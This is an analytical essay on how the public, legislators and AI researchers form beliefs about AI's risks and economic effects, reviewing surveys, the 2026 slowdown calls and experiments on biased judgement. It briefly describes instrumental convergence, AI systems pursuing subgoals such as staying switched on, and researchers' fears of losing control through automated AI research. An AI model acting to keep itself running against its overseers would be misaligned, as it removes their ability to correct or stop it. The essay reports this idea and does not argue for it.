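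The researchers sorted people by latent class analysis, which looks for groups whose members answer several questions in similar ways. Suppose a survey asks only whether AI will replace workers and whether it will lower wages, and half of respondents say yes to each. If the two answers were unrelated, a quarter of people would say yes to both. Suppose that 41 percent do. The method could explain the surplus by positing two equally large groups, one whose members say yes to each question 90 percent of the time and one whose members do so 10 percent of the time:

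0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.41

Someone who says yes twice then has a 99 percent chance of belonging to the first group (0.405 ÷ 0.41). Someone who says yes once is equally likely to belong to either group. Real analyses use more questions, and researchers choose the number of groups by comparing how well models with different numbers of groups fit the data.

Magistro (2026) identifies four groups in *Mapping the Mindsets*. "Complementers" think AI will help workers do their jobs, "Substituters" think it will replace them, "Uncertains" don't know what it will do, and "Skeptics" doubt its promised effects. The Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans' Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace* instead describes Skeptics as people without decisive views. Someone who doubts AI's promises rates its capability low, while someone without decisive views may have no opinion of its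 capability. Borwein and colleagues report that a significant portion of the public saw AI as a threat that would harm consumers and replace workers' skills.

The groups also wanted different policies. Substituters favoured measures that would delay job losses, such as taxes on automation, limits on immigration and heavy regulation of AI. Complementers preferred to help workers adapt, through retraining or insurance against falling wages. These preferences fit each group's beliefs, since retraining is of little use to someone who thinks AI will take the new job too. People who already wanted to restrict immigration and tax companies may also have found it natural to see AI as another threat to workers.

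Borwein and colleagues found that these beliefs divided voters along existing party lines. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes the study as evidence that politicians could easily exploit the division. But Substituters liked policies associated with both American parties. Republicans usually want tighter limits on immigration, and Democrats are usually more willing to tax and regulate business. The survey also took place when Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats, which has since reversed. Magistro plans to survey 2,000 people in each of four waves over 18 months, measuring their occupational exposure and how much risk they see to their own jobs. That should show whether the belief types follow party, work or both.

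The groups depend on the survey's questions. *Whose AI?*, an earlier study of 2,700 Americans, applied the same method to questions about general risks and benefits and found five groups, including an "ambivalent" one that saw plenty of both. Many Americans still expect both. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5 percent of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes and 51.7 percent agreed that it would have valuable ones, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

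### Politicians and their constituents

A companion survey, *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI*, asked similar questions of 1,100 local politicians in Canada and 5,510 of the people they represent. The most common view among the politicians was that technology complements workers, and they favoured long-term policies. Their constituents were more likely to expect technology to replace workers and to want protection from short-term harm. The gap remained after adjusting for the main differences in background between the two groups.

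Politicians were less positive about technology's economic benefits in places where earlier automation had affected many workers. They may have learned from what happened to local factories or adopted the views of voters who lost their jobs. Either explanation fits this result better than the idea that people in power are optimistic regardless of local conditions.

*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) surveyed 129 American state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and found no clear party line on AI's dangers.

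| View | Democrats | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support legislation on privacy | 70% | 61% |
| Prefer formal government regulation to softer oversight | 67% | 38% |

Legislators of both parties mostly shared beliefs about AI's dangers but disagreed about what the government should do. Overall, 65 percent thought it better to start regulating now than to wait, and the parties did not differ significantly on this. The sample was too small to say much more. Only about 2 percent of the legislators invited took part, and with roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, a gap of up to about 17 points on this question could be due to chance. Jacobson and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Horowitz and Kahn, in which local officials of both parties supported using AI to plan for natural disasters.

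Jacobson and colleagues studied four episodes of state lawmaking to see how this agreement might break down, and identified four possible triggers of party conflict.

The first is how supporters define the problem. A 2019 Idaho bill dealt with software that assesses defendants before trial. Supporters initially argued that such software could be racially biased, which opponents disputed. The bill's Republican sponsor then stressed that nobody could see how the software worked, and the legislature dropped a requirement to show that it was free of bias. The revised bill passed unanimously.

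The choice of policy tool can also divide the parties. In 2019, Illinois legislators from both parties agreed that employers should tell applicants and get their consent before using AI to review their video interviews. Two years later, a small group of Republicans voted against making some employers report the race of applicants they screened with AI.

The other two triggers are the interest groups that get involved and the existing policy area that politicians connect the issue to. Colorado's 2021 bill on AI in insurance set insurers against civil rights and consumer groups, and passed on a party-line vote. A 2022 bill restricting facial recognition attracted more Republican support, even though it imposed tougher rules. Six academics gave evidence for that bill, while none had appeared at the insurance hearings.

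These triggers are hard to separate with so few cases. Race was central to the Idaho dispute, the Illinois amendment and the Colorado insurance bill, so the parties may just have been repeating an old argument about discrimination. That would still support the broader claim that AI becomes partisan when politicians connect it to an issue that is already partisan. Jacobson and colleagues think this has become more common since 2022, as lobbying has grown more organised and proposals have moved from notification to stricter rules.

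### Perceived risk, ideology and occupation

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. People who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to agree that it needs regulation, but gender, occupation and left-right ideology made no significant difference to views on regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that worries about losing work to AI are "broadly shared rather than concentrated in specific groups".

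That conclusion doesn't follow, because the regression compared people who perceived the same level of risk. If an occupation changes what people want by changing how much risk they see, holding perceived risk constant removes the effect the regression is meant to find. In a hypothetical example, 100 clerks and 100 managers rate their support for regulation from 1 to 7.

| | See low risk | See high risk | Average support |
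| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clerks | 20 people, support 5 | 80 people, support 6 | 5.8 |
| Managers | 60 people, support 5 | 40 people, support 6 | 5.4 |

The clerks are on average 0.4 points more supportive. But clerks and managers who see the same risk give identical answers, so a regression that includes perceived risk would estimate the effect of occupation as zero. The same problem affects ideology and gender. Lundgren and Tallberg's regression also adjusted for knowledge of AI and for trust in government and technology companies, through which ideology could also affect opinion. Leaving out all these variables would show the full difference between groups, although it still wouldn't prove that occupation or ideology caused it. The measure of occupation was also crude, with only four categories and no score for exposure to AI.

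Another part of the study avoids this problem by comparing groups without holding perceived risk constant. In a conjoint experiment, respondents chose between pairs of invented proposals whose features varied at random. A proposal was about 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen if it aimed to protect people from AI's harms rather than to promote innovation. Left-wing and right-wing respondents made similar choices, which is better evidence that ideology matters little than the regression was. But Lundgren and Tallberg measured ideology with three questions about income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibilities. Pooling the answers from seven countries could also hide a divide that exists in only one or two of them.

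Social position made a difference. Safety's advantage over innovation was 8.5 points smaller among the 1,632 people who had high education, high income and a professional or managerial job than among the 6,446 who had none of these. People who expect to benefit from AI may care more about innovation, but this comparison can't separate the effect of a person's job from the effects of income and education. The more privileged group also had a stronger preference for governments, rather than technology companies, to write the rules, which is hard to explain by a financial interest in AI.

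### Trust and knowledge

Trust is more clearly related to opinions about who should control AI than to opinions about whether anyone should. In Lundgren and Tallberg's regression, neither trust in technology companies nor trust in government was related to general support for regulation, though the regression has the flaw already described. In the conjoint experiment, people who trusted their government had a stronger preference for rules written by governments. People who trusted technology companies had a weaker preference for government-written rules, but still slightly favored them.

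*In AI We Trust* (2025), a nationally representative American survey, found that people who trusted those in charge of AI to manage it responsibly were more supportive of AI, partly because they saw fewer risks and more benefits. The link between trust and support differed between liberals and conservatives, as did the link between trust and the media they followed. But trusting someone to manage AI responsibly is very close to believing that AI won't do much harm, so this question can't show which belief came first. Asking about trust in business or government generally would be a fairer test.

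Knowledge of AI could affect opinion by informing people, or it could divide them further, as scientific literacy seemed to do on climate change. Lundgren and Tallberg tested knowledge with three questions, one of which asked people to recognise Anthropic as an AI company. The 23 percent or so who got all three right were more supportive of regulation and more inclined to have governments write it, but they didn't differ much from others on safety and innovation.

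A proper parallel to the climate study would test whether left and right are further apart among people who know more about AI. Lundgren and Tallberg had the data for this test, but they compared people by knowledge and by ideology separately. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues came closest when they found that egalitarian members of the public were more supportive of autonomous weapons than other people were, while egalitarian technology workers were less supportive. Perhaps people need to know something about a technology before they can tell which position suits their values. But the technology workers differed from the public in many other ways, and they may have heard their colleagues' campaigns against these weapons.

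### Differences between countries

Average agreement that AI needs regulation ranged from 4.8 in India to 5.6 in China on Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-point scale, with Britain at 5.5 and the United States at 5.4. These gaps are small compared with the differences between people within most of the countries. They are also hard to interpret, because Chinese respondents rated every proposal in the conjoint experiment higher than others did. In choices between two proposals, which avoid that problem, the preference for safety over innovation was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, and weakest in India and China, where people may be more hopeful that technology will make them richer.

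The influence of ideology also seems to vary by place. *Will AI Take My Job?* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed answers from more than 48,000 people in 16 Latin American countries between 2017 and 2023, and found that education and political orientation were the most consistent predictors of fear of losing work to AI and robots. *Understanding public perceptions of revolutionary technology* (Wen and Chen), a study of 502 people in Taiwan, found that ideology had only a limited connection with how beneficial people thought AI was. Knowledge of AI and reading science news mattered more, at least for AI built for one particular task.

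## AI developers, investors and professional critics

People who argue about AI often accuse one another of believing what benefits them financially. They accuse AI developers of exaggerating or hiding its danger, and writers, artists and academics of refusing to see what it can do.

### The accusations

Some critics think developers play down danger to avoid regulation. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of research there and at OpenAI, and posted that AI developers "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. He also wrote that many executives and senior researchers soften their wording in the press to sound sensible. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces his post.

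Other critics think developers exaggerate the danger. The developers may be advertising, since software that could wipe out humanity sounds powerful enough to be worth buying. Or they may want safety rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is often accused of the second motive. Some online critics read his *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, as an attempt to get competitors banned, especially foreign ones that give their models away. Quartz described an essay he published in January as partly "a positioning statement". The blogger saanyaojha rejects the charge in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, noting that Amodei takes opposing arguments seriously and admits he may be wrong. A skilled lobbyist would do the same, so this is weak evidence of sincerity.

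Anyone who believes both that developers hide the danger and that they exaggerate it can explain whatever a developer says. The two charges are testable only if they predict different things. Developers who hide the danger should be more alarmed in private than in public, while those who exaggerate it should be calmer in private. Coxon's post supports the first prediction, but it is one person's account of conversations that outsiders can't check.

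Some people accuse writers, artists and academics of denying AI's abilities because AI threatens their income and standing. Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, philosophers and students at Boston University, cite the psychologist Paul Bloom, who compares asking academics about ChatGPT to asking taxi drivers about Uber.

### What AI researchers believe

Surveys give very different impressions of how alarmed AI researchers are. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked them how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and half answered 5 percent or more. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among about 20,000 researchers invited to take part, but declined after reading the questions. He objected that asking such questions promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence, according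 to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If many other sceptics also declined, the survey overstates alarm, although its organisers found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates.

A team at University College London instead asked over 4,000 researchers an open question about what worried them most. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes that "our survey suggests not", and Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) reports that 3 percent named existential risk. The two surveys are compatible, because a researcher who sees a 5 percent chance of extinction may still worry more about disinformation, which is already happening. The UCL survey question left out anyone who would have ranked extinction second.

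Researchers may have become more cautious since then. Tech Brew (2025) reported survey results in which four in ten opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29 percent were in favour. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping work on frontier models, the most capable ones. Anyone who wants to slow down must also oppose going as fast as possible, so if opinion hadn't changed, the share who wanted to slow or stop should have been smaller than the four in ten in the earlier survey. Or the surveys may have reached different kinds of researchers. Either way, economic self-interest doesn't easily explain why people with careers in AI would want less of it, though academics who can't afford to build frontier models have less to lose from a slowdown.

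Comparing researchers with different employers is a more direct test of whether pay matters. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey emailed to 1,090 people with a background in machine learning, most of whom had published papers at a leading conference. It received 111 responses. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists. The next table shows average agreement with four statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

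| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

People in industry agreed slightly more than academics that the risks are overstated, but they agreed less with the other three statements. The industry averages are all multiples of 1/14 and the safety averages are all multiples of 1/7, so these groups probably had only 14 and 7 people. All the differences between industry and academia could easily be due to chance. Field's data therefore show no sign that working for a company makes researchers dismissive of the risks, but the sample was too small to detect a moderate effect.

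Safety researchers in the survey were clearly more alarmed about AI than the other respondents. Their careers also give them a stake in AI being dangerous, but people tend to choose that career because they already believe AI is dangerous. Most of these researchers had taken part in the AI safety fellowship that funded the survey.

Field attributes much of experts' dismissal of AI risk to unfamiliarity with safety research. The least concerned experts knew least about ideas such as "instrumental convergence", the tendency of AI systems with different goals to pursue the same subgoals, like staying switched on. Of all respondents, 63 percent had never heard of this idea or had only heard of it. But familiarity with it correlated only weakly (−0.23) with the belief that risks are overstated, and seven safety researchers who knew the term and feared the risks could account for much of that correlation.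 People who fear AI are also more likely to read about it. When Field randomly assigned respondents to read different passages, including warnings about technology and a news story that didn't mention catastrophe, their opinions hardly changed. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but the result doesn't support the idea that experts are dismissive only because they haven't heard the arguments.

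Many experts held mixed views on catastrophic risks. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, and 43 percent agreed that they are overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

Interviews suggest that company and university researchers differ more in their beliefs about future capability. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more sceptical than researchers at frontier companies that this would lead to explosive growth in AI's abilities.

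Both advertising and experience could explain this difference. A company that may soon automate its own research looks like an excellent investment, but company researchers also see new models before anyone else does. Only nine interviewees were academics, and many of the interviewees were chosen because they had published on self-improving AI or knew people who had thought about it.

### Investors

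Claims about what investors believe about AI are mostly guesswork. Nobody seems to have published a survey comparing people who own AI shares with similar people who don't. Such a survey would be hard to interpret anyway, because people buy shares in technologies they already believe in. Researchers could test the effect of ownership more cleanly by giving AI shares to randomly chosen people and asking them about AI some months later.

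Investors deciding whether to buy shares in AI companies have a reason to judge AI accurately, because they lose money if they overestimate it. Once they own shares, they gain if other people become more optimistic, which gives them a reason to promote AI and perhaps to believe their own claims. The effect on their beliefs about AI's danger is even less clear, because describing a model as frighteningly powerful might attract customers or lead to a ban.

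A company's need for investors is also weak evidence of what its staff believe. A startup founder told Field and colleagues that many researchers care mainly about superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), while their employers "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and must show growing revenue. Similarly, the technology workers in O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' survey expected more benefit from AI than the public did but were no less supportive of regulation.

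### The calls for a slowdown in September 2026

On 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay calling for a global slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly agreed that AI development should slow down, as Isaac (2026) reported in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*. Company heads who say that their own products are improving too fast can seem credible because the admission appears to go so strongly against their own interests.

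How much an AI company would lose by slowing down depends on whether its rivals slow down too. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that thinks the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. If the leader stopped improving its best models, the rival would need about a year to catch up. A company that stopped alone would therefore risk losing its position. If every company stopped together, today's leaders would stay ahead and might make more money for a while. In one of the group's proposals, companies pause work on frontier capabilities and use all their computing power to serve customers. Another proposal would probably reduce revenue more, because it reserves some computing power for published safety research (25 percent in the group's example, with 70 percent for customers).

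Amodei called for a global slowdown, so his call isn't evidence that Anthropic would give up its lead. Zvi (2026) noted in *AI #195* that both Anthropic and OpenAI had released new models by 19 November. Anthropic's release isn't necessarily hypocritical, since Amodei had written that progress would "still seem fast" after a slowdown, and a company that thinks only a joint slowdown will work has little reason to start one alone.

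Sceptics also pointed to the timing. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November, and an article cited in *Who Can Say No?* (2026) had discussed a potential $2.8 trillion listing. A warning that AI is becoming too powerful could be good publicity for a company about to sell shares. A more charitable reading is that a company with that much at stake would hardly choose that moment to ask governments to limit its growth. Events earlier in the year give some reason to take the risk of restrictions seriously. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of another model after officials judged its capabilities to be similar.

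A company can win credit for proposing a slowdown that it doesn't expect to happen. Martin thought the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely (*Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*), and an expert quoted by CNA thought one might be harder to negotiate than the nuclear treaties of the Cold War (*Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown*, 2026). The US and Chinese governments each seem to have suspected that a slowdown would benefit the other. President Trump objected that China would gain an advantage (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026), and China called the proposal a "Cold War tactic" (TechRadar, *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*).

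The leaders' earlier statements make a publicity stunt less likely. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already favoured a slower pace at the World Economic Forum in early 2026, though they doubted that countries could agree on one. In July, over a thousand employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. In a copy of the list saved on 28 July, akrolsmir (2026) counted 267 anonymous signatures out of 1,134. Anonymous signers gain no publicity, and they may have feared repercussions for signing.

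Agreement among people with different incentives is better evidence than agreement among chief executives. On 28 September, 22 researchers warned that automated AI research could lead to a loss of control and, at worst, human extinction. They included the professors Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior figures from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta (정, 2026, *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"*). They proposed that regulators place permanent inspectors inside AI companies and have a way to halt development that fails safety standards. A company scientist who wanted to avoid interference would be unlikely to propose this, though it could still burden small companies more than large ones. The 22 chose to write together, so their agreement doesn't show what researchers in general think.

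All this makes it likely that many developers, including some who run companies, sincerely fear what they are building. It is weaker evidence that their fears are justified, because sincere people can be wrong and colleagues can talk one another into alarm as well as out of it.

### Writers, artists and academics

Kumar and colleagues argue that incentives mislead AI's critics as well as its promoters. They think Musk, Altman and Amodei are more likely to believe their own hype than to be lying when they make grand predictions. They also argue that intellectuals and artists accept weak arguments against AI because it threatens their income and makes their skills less special, and that other writers supply such arguments in return for attention. People whose jobs are safe may join in to show solidarity, or because they trust colleagues who criticise AI, which can be a reasonable way to form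 a belief.

The best evidence that self-interest shapes professional critics' views of AI is an apparent change of principle on copyright. Artists and academics have often opposed strict copyright and defended file sharing and remixes, but many now object that AI companies trained models on creative work without permission. If the same people changed their position when their own incomes were at risk, motivated reasoning is a natural explanation. But they may not be the same people, and someone can consistently tolerate a fan copying a song but object to a company copying millions for profit.

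The essay offers an argument rather than measurements, and other explanations fit some of its examples equally well. It suggests that humanities professors see AI mainly as a plagiarism tool because their students use it that way. People can form such a view from unrepresentative experience without wanting it to be true. The same applies to critics who, according to Kumar and colleagues, have tried only models that are several years old.

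A threat to people's income doesn't obviously lead them to deny that AI is capable, either. An illustrator who thinks AI will take her clients must think it can produce something they will accept. She can fear AI and also despise its pictures only if she expects clients to settle for bad ones, much as Dolores, the hospital clerk, expects her managers to buy a system that doesn't work.

In online forums, people who worry about catastrophic risk have raised a related fear that dislike of AI will turn into denial of what it can do, because people resist admitting that something they hate has strengths. Some report seeing such denial in two educated groups with opposite politics. Progressives who campaign against corporate power may see talk of superintelligence as a distraction, while enthusiasts for rapid development, some of whom have businesses that depend on AI, may think of it only as a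 tool that helps people. These observations come from conversations and comment threads, where angry people are easy to find. Experiments can test more directly whether a threat makes people deny AI's abilities.

### When a speaker's interest is a reason for doubt

A self-interested warning about AI may be worthless as evidence, but that gives a reader no reason to become less worried than before. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 25 percent chance that a new AI model is dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 3. The head of the company that made it then warns that it is dangerous. If the reader thinks the company would issue such a warning 90 percent of the time whether or not the model was dangerous, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.9 = 1, and by Bayes' theorem the odds stay at 1 to 3.

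If warnings instead reduce the company's sales, the reader might expect one 60 percent of the time if the model were dangerous and 20 percent of the time if it weren't. The ratio is then 3, and the probability rises to 50 percent. So a speaker's interest matters only through its effect on how often the speaker would say the same thing if it were false. To take that interest into account, the reader has to know whether the speaker gains or loses by making the claim, and people dispute this about AI companies.

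The speaker's interest counts against the claim only if the warning is more likely when the model is safe than when it is dangerous, which is rarely plausible. If people with a strong motive to prove something have had every opportunity to find good evidence and offer only bad evidence, the lack of good evidence, rather than the motive itself, counts against their claim.

Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is known as the genetic fallacy. Kumar and colleagues say that a critic's motives don't refute the criticism, and they answer the arguments instead. For example, they respond to the complaint that using chatbots harms the climate with figures that readers can check without knowing who gains from them: a year of heavy use produces about 11 kilograms of carbon dioxide, while the average American is responsible for 14 tonnes.

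Interested speakers can still mislead with accurate numbers by choosing which ones to give. A figure for one user is little help in judging the environmental impact of the whole industry, which forecasters expect to double or triple within five years, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge. Readers can guard against this by looking for what the other side would add. This works well for public questions such as emissions or the quality of a translation, but badly for claims about a company's unreleased models, because outsiders have little to check them against. The speaker's interest matters most in those cases.

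## Experiments on how people judge AI's abilities

Some people accuse writers and academics of underrating AI because it threatens them. Researchers can test for this kind of bias by showing people figures on an AI system's performance and checking whether they interpret the figures correctly. The correct answer depends only on arithmetic, so researchers don't need to settle how capable AI is.

### The same figures for and against AI

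Hemesath and Tepe (2025), in *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, ran two such experiments in Germany after publicly registering their plans. They adapted the number task that Kahan's team used with skin cream and handgun bans. In one experiment, 1,692 adults saw a table of invented results on how satisfied people were with how their parking permit applications were handled. The table below shows one version, with the percentages that participants had to work out for themselves.

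| Applications handled by | Satisfied | Dissatisfied | Share satisfied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specialised clerks | 348 | 98 | 78% |
| AI | 202 | 41 | 83% |

As in the skin cream task, the row with the larger numbers looks better at a glance but has the lower rate. In another version, the researchers swapped the numbers between the two rows, so the clerks had the higher rate. Two further versions compared "Municipality A" with "Municipality B" to measure how well people did the calculation when it didn't involve AI. Each participant saw one of the four versions and chose which row showed the better result.

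The other experiment gave 2,464 people similar tables on two more serious subjects. One compared the safety of self-driving and conventional cars, using the same numbers as the skin cream task. The second compared AI with psychiatric experts at predicting whether prisoners would reoffend after early release.

Before showing participants a table, Hemesath and Tepe asked them about their general attitudes to AI, such as whether they found it exciting, useful or sinister, and whether the government should regulate it more strictly. The next table shows how accuracy differed from that of people who saw neutral labels, both when the correct answer suited the participant's views and when it did not.

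| Subject | Effect of attitudes to AI | Effect of views on regulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parking permits | About 20 points better if welcome, over 20 points worse if unwelcome | No clear effect |
| Self-driving cars | Similarly strong | Slight and uncertain |
| Reoffending | Clearly worse if unwelcome, no clear effect if welcome | Up to 15 points worse if unwelcome, no clear effect if welcome |

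The largest effects are for people at the extremes of the attitude scale, so a typical participant was less biased than this.

Hemesath and Tepe think attitudes mattered more consistently than views on regulation because attitudes are more emotional and linked to personality and general trust. A simpler explanation is that people can want strict rules for something they think works well. American surveys found that people who expected to benefit from AI supported regulating it about as much as everyone else, so people who want more regulation may not mind seeing good results for AI. In the German data, the correlation between wanting stricter regulation and having negative attitudes to AI was only 0.31.

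The attitude scales were also more reliable than the regulation measure. The scales combined many questions with highly consistent answers, while answers to the regulation questions were so inconsistent that Hemesath and Tepe used only one of them in their main analysis. When they used another, on whether people should judge AI's benefits and drawbacks for themselves, the effects were considerably larger.

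Motivated reasoning may explain these results, but so may guesses based on sincere beliefs about AI. The attitude scales cover AI's usefulness and its errors, so they partly measure what people believe about its abilities. Someone who sincerely thinks AI makes a lot of mistakes, and doesn't want to do the division, will guess that the clerks did better. Guessing was probably common, because participants had only two answers to choose from and got the parking permit question right just 52 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for the question on cars and 61 percent for the one on reoffending. Putting percentages in the table, which reduced bias in the British experiment on prayer rooms, would help show how much of the effect comes from guessing.

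Hemesath and Tepe also point out that people may doubt the figures because they doubt the source, and suggest testing this by varying the source. They found no substantial difference in bias between people with more and less education, or between people on the left and right, although their samples were too small for a reliable test. The experiments don't show where people's attitudes came from, so we can't tell from them whether people with an economic stake in AI misread the evidence more than others.

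### Exponential growth

People might also underrate AI because of exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate a quantity that keeps multiplying by the same factor.

Suppose the longest task an AI model can complete takes a person one hour, and that this length doubles every four months. After eight months, it is four hours. A manager notices that it grew by two hours in the last four months and assumes it will keep growing by two hours every four months.

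| Months since the start | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actual length in hours | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Manager's forecast in hours | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |

Her forecast is a quarter too low for month 12 and more than four-fifths too low for month 24. Starting again from newer data would help only briefly. In month 24, she would see that the length had just grown by 32 hours and forecast 96 hours for month 28, which is again a quarter below the true figure of 128.

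Meikle (2018), in *Unaware or Unaccepting*, measured this bias by asking 455 Americans to guess, without calculating, how much $1 would grow to at various rates of return. At 10 percent a year for 20 years, 61 percent guessed too low. At 50 percent a year for 20 years, almost everyone did, and the typical guess was about $40, while the right answer was $3,325. Over 40 years at the same rate, the typical guess was about $135, and the right answer was over $11 million. People weren't quite assuming linear growth, since adding a flat 50 cents a year would produce only $21 after 40 years.

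Even experts on exponential growth bias can make mistakes about exponential growth. In the University of Kansas' *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds*, Meikle, who later wrote a journal article on the bias with Bryan Bonner (Meikle and Bonner, *Unaware and Unaccepting*), puts the value of a penny doubled 64 times at "more than 184 billion dollars". The correct figure is about 184 quadrillion dollars, a million times as much.

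It is less clear that this bias explains what people believe about AI. In September 2017, Meikle asked 213 Americans when computers would be able to do various things, including some that computers had already done. The median answer for beating a professional poker player was 2020, though an AI system had done it earlier in 2017. The median for identifying types of cancer was 2030, though Meikle dates that achievement to 2016. Between 5 and 15 percent of people thought computers would never do things that computers had already done. But even people who were good at picturing growth could give these answers if they hadn't seen the news.

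In another of Meikle's studies, lay people predicted faster AI progress than experts had, contrary to the theory and to what Meikle expected. The median lay person gave even odds that machines would do most jobs as well as a typical human by 2040, while the experts' median was 2045. For a computer passing an hour-long Turing test, in which it has to convince a questioner that it might be human, the lay median was 2030 and the experts' was 2040. The expert surveys were several years older, and experts might have given earlier dates by 2017. Still, people who are bad at compound interest evidently don't always expect AI to progress slowly.

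### Unwelcome conclusions

Meikle also tested whether people reject conclusions about AI because they dislike them. In one experiment, 802 people chose how much more or less intelligent computers were than humans, and how fast computers were improving. The survey then calculated what their answers implied. For example, someone who thought humans were 1,000 times more intelligent than computers, and that computers improved by 50 percent a year, was told that computers would be about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans in 50 years. Other participants answered the same questions about chimpanzees.

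People agreed less with the implications of their own answers when the answers concerned humans than when they concerned chimpanzees. Average agreement on a seven-point scale was 4.29 for humans and 4.54 for chimpanzees. Among people who had chosen a growth rate of at least 50 percent, the averages were 4.31 for humans and 4.89 for chimpanzees. Meikle attributes the difference to a wish for humans to stay superior. But many people may already think computers are cleverer than chimpanzees, so they may find the conclusion about chimpanzees more plausible as well as more welcome. People can also reasonably respond to an absurd-sounding result by deciding that one of their earlier answers was wrong, especially as it isn't clear what "600,000 times more intelligent" would mean.

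Another experiment kept the prediction about AI the same and varied its consequences. The 639 participants rated their agreement with four predictions, including one that by 2060 computers and robots would be able to do most tasks humans can do today. Some people read only the prediction, some also read that this would free humans to pursue their passions, and others read that it would cause mass unemployment. Average agreement was 4.16 for the plain predictions, 4.15 for the positive versions and 3.66 for the negative ones.

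A person can believe that AI will do most tasks but doubt that mass unemployment will follow, so lower agreement with the negative version doesn't necessarily mean that people thought AI was less capable. But agreement didn't fall for the positive version, which also added a claim. Either people wanted the pleasant consequence to be true or they found it more plausible than mass unemployment.

In a third experiment, with 909 people, Meikle varied both the consequences of AI and how fast it was spreading. Participants were again less willing to accept bad consequences, but this reluctance wasn't significantly greater when AI was spreading faster. It should have been greater if disliking a conclusion made people worse at thinking about growth.

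### Threats to human distinctiveness

People who feel threatened by AI may change their minds about what makes humans special instead of denying what machines can do. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes how the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin became interested in this when the program AlphaGo was beating the best players of the board game Go. They noticed that people discussing it often sounded defensive and turned to what AI still couldn't do.

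Santoro and Monin listed 20 human attributes. They thought humans shared ten of them with AI, such as using logic, using language and remembering things. The other ten seemed distinctively human, such as having a personality, being moral and having relationships. About 800 people then read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees, and rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctively human attributes as more essential than those who had read about trees did. In a later experiment, just telling people that AI was improving had the same effect.

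People who read about AI thought logic was as important to being human as other people did, although Santoro and Monin had also expected them to play down the attributes that humans share with AI. The experiments therefore show that people put more value on what machines lack, not that they deny machines can reason. People might do this without feeling threatened, because reading about machines could make human warmth more noticeable.

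The experiments took place before ChatGPT became widely known. In an article for SPSP, a professional society for psychologists, Santoro and Monin ask whether people who routinely use tools like it still feel threatened by advances in AI.

Machines that resemble people may produce a different reaction. PsyPost covers experiments like those in *AI induced dehumanization*, in which participants saw a robot dance and show emotion. They then thought of other people as less human if the robot's abilities were similar to a human's, but as more human if its abilities were far beyond a human's. People may contrast themselves with AI only when they see it as a clearly different kind of thing.

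### Judging AI as if it were a person

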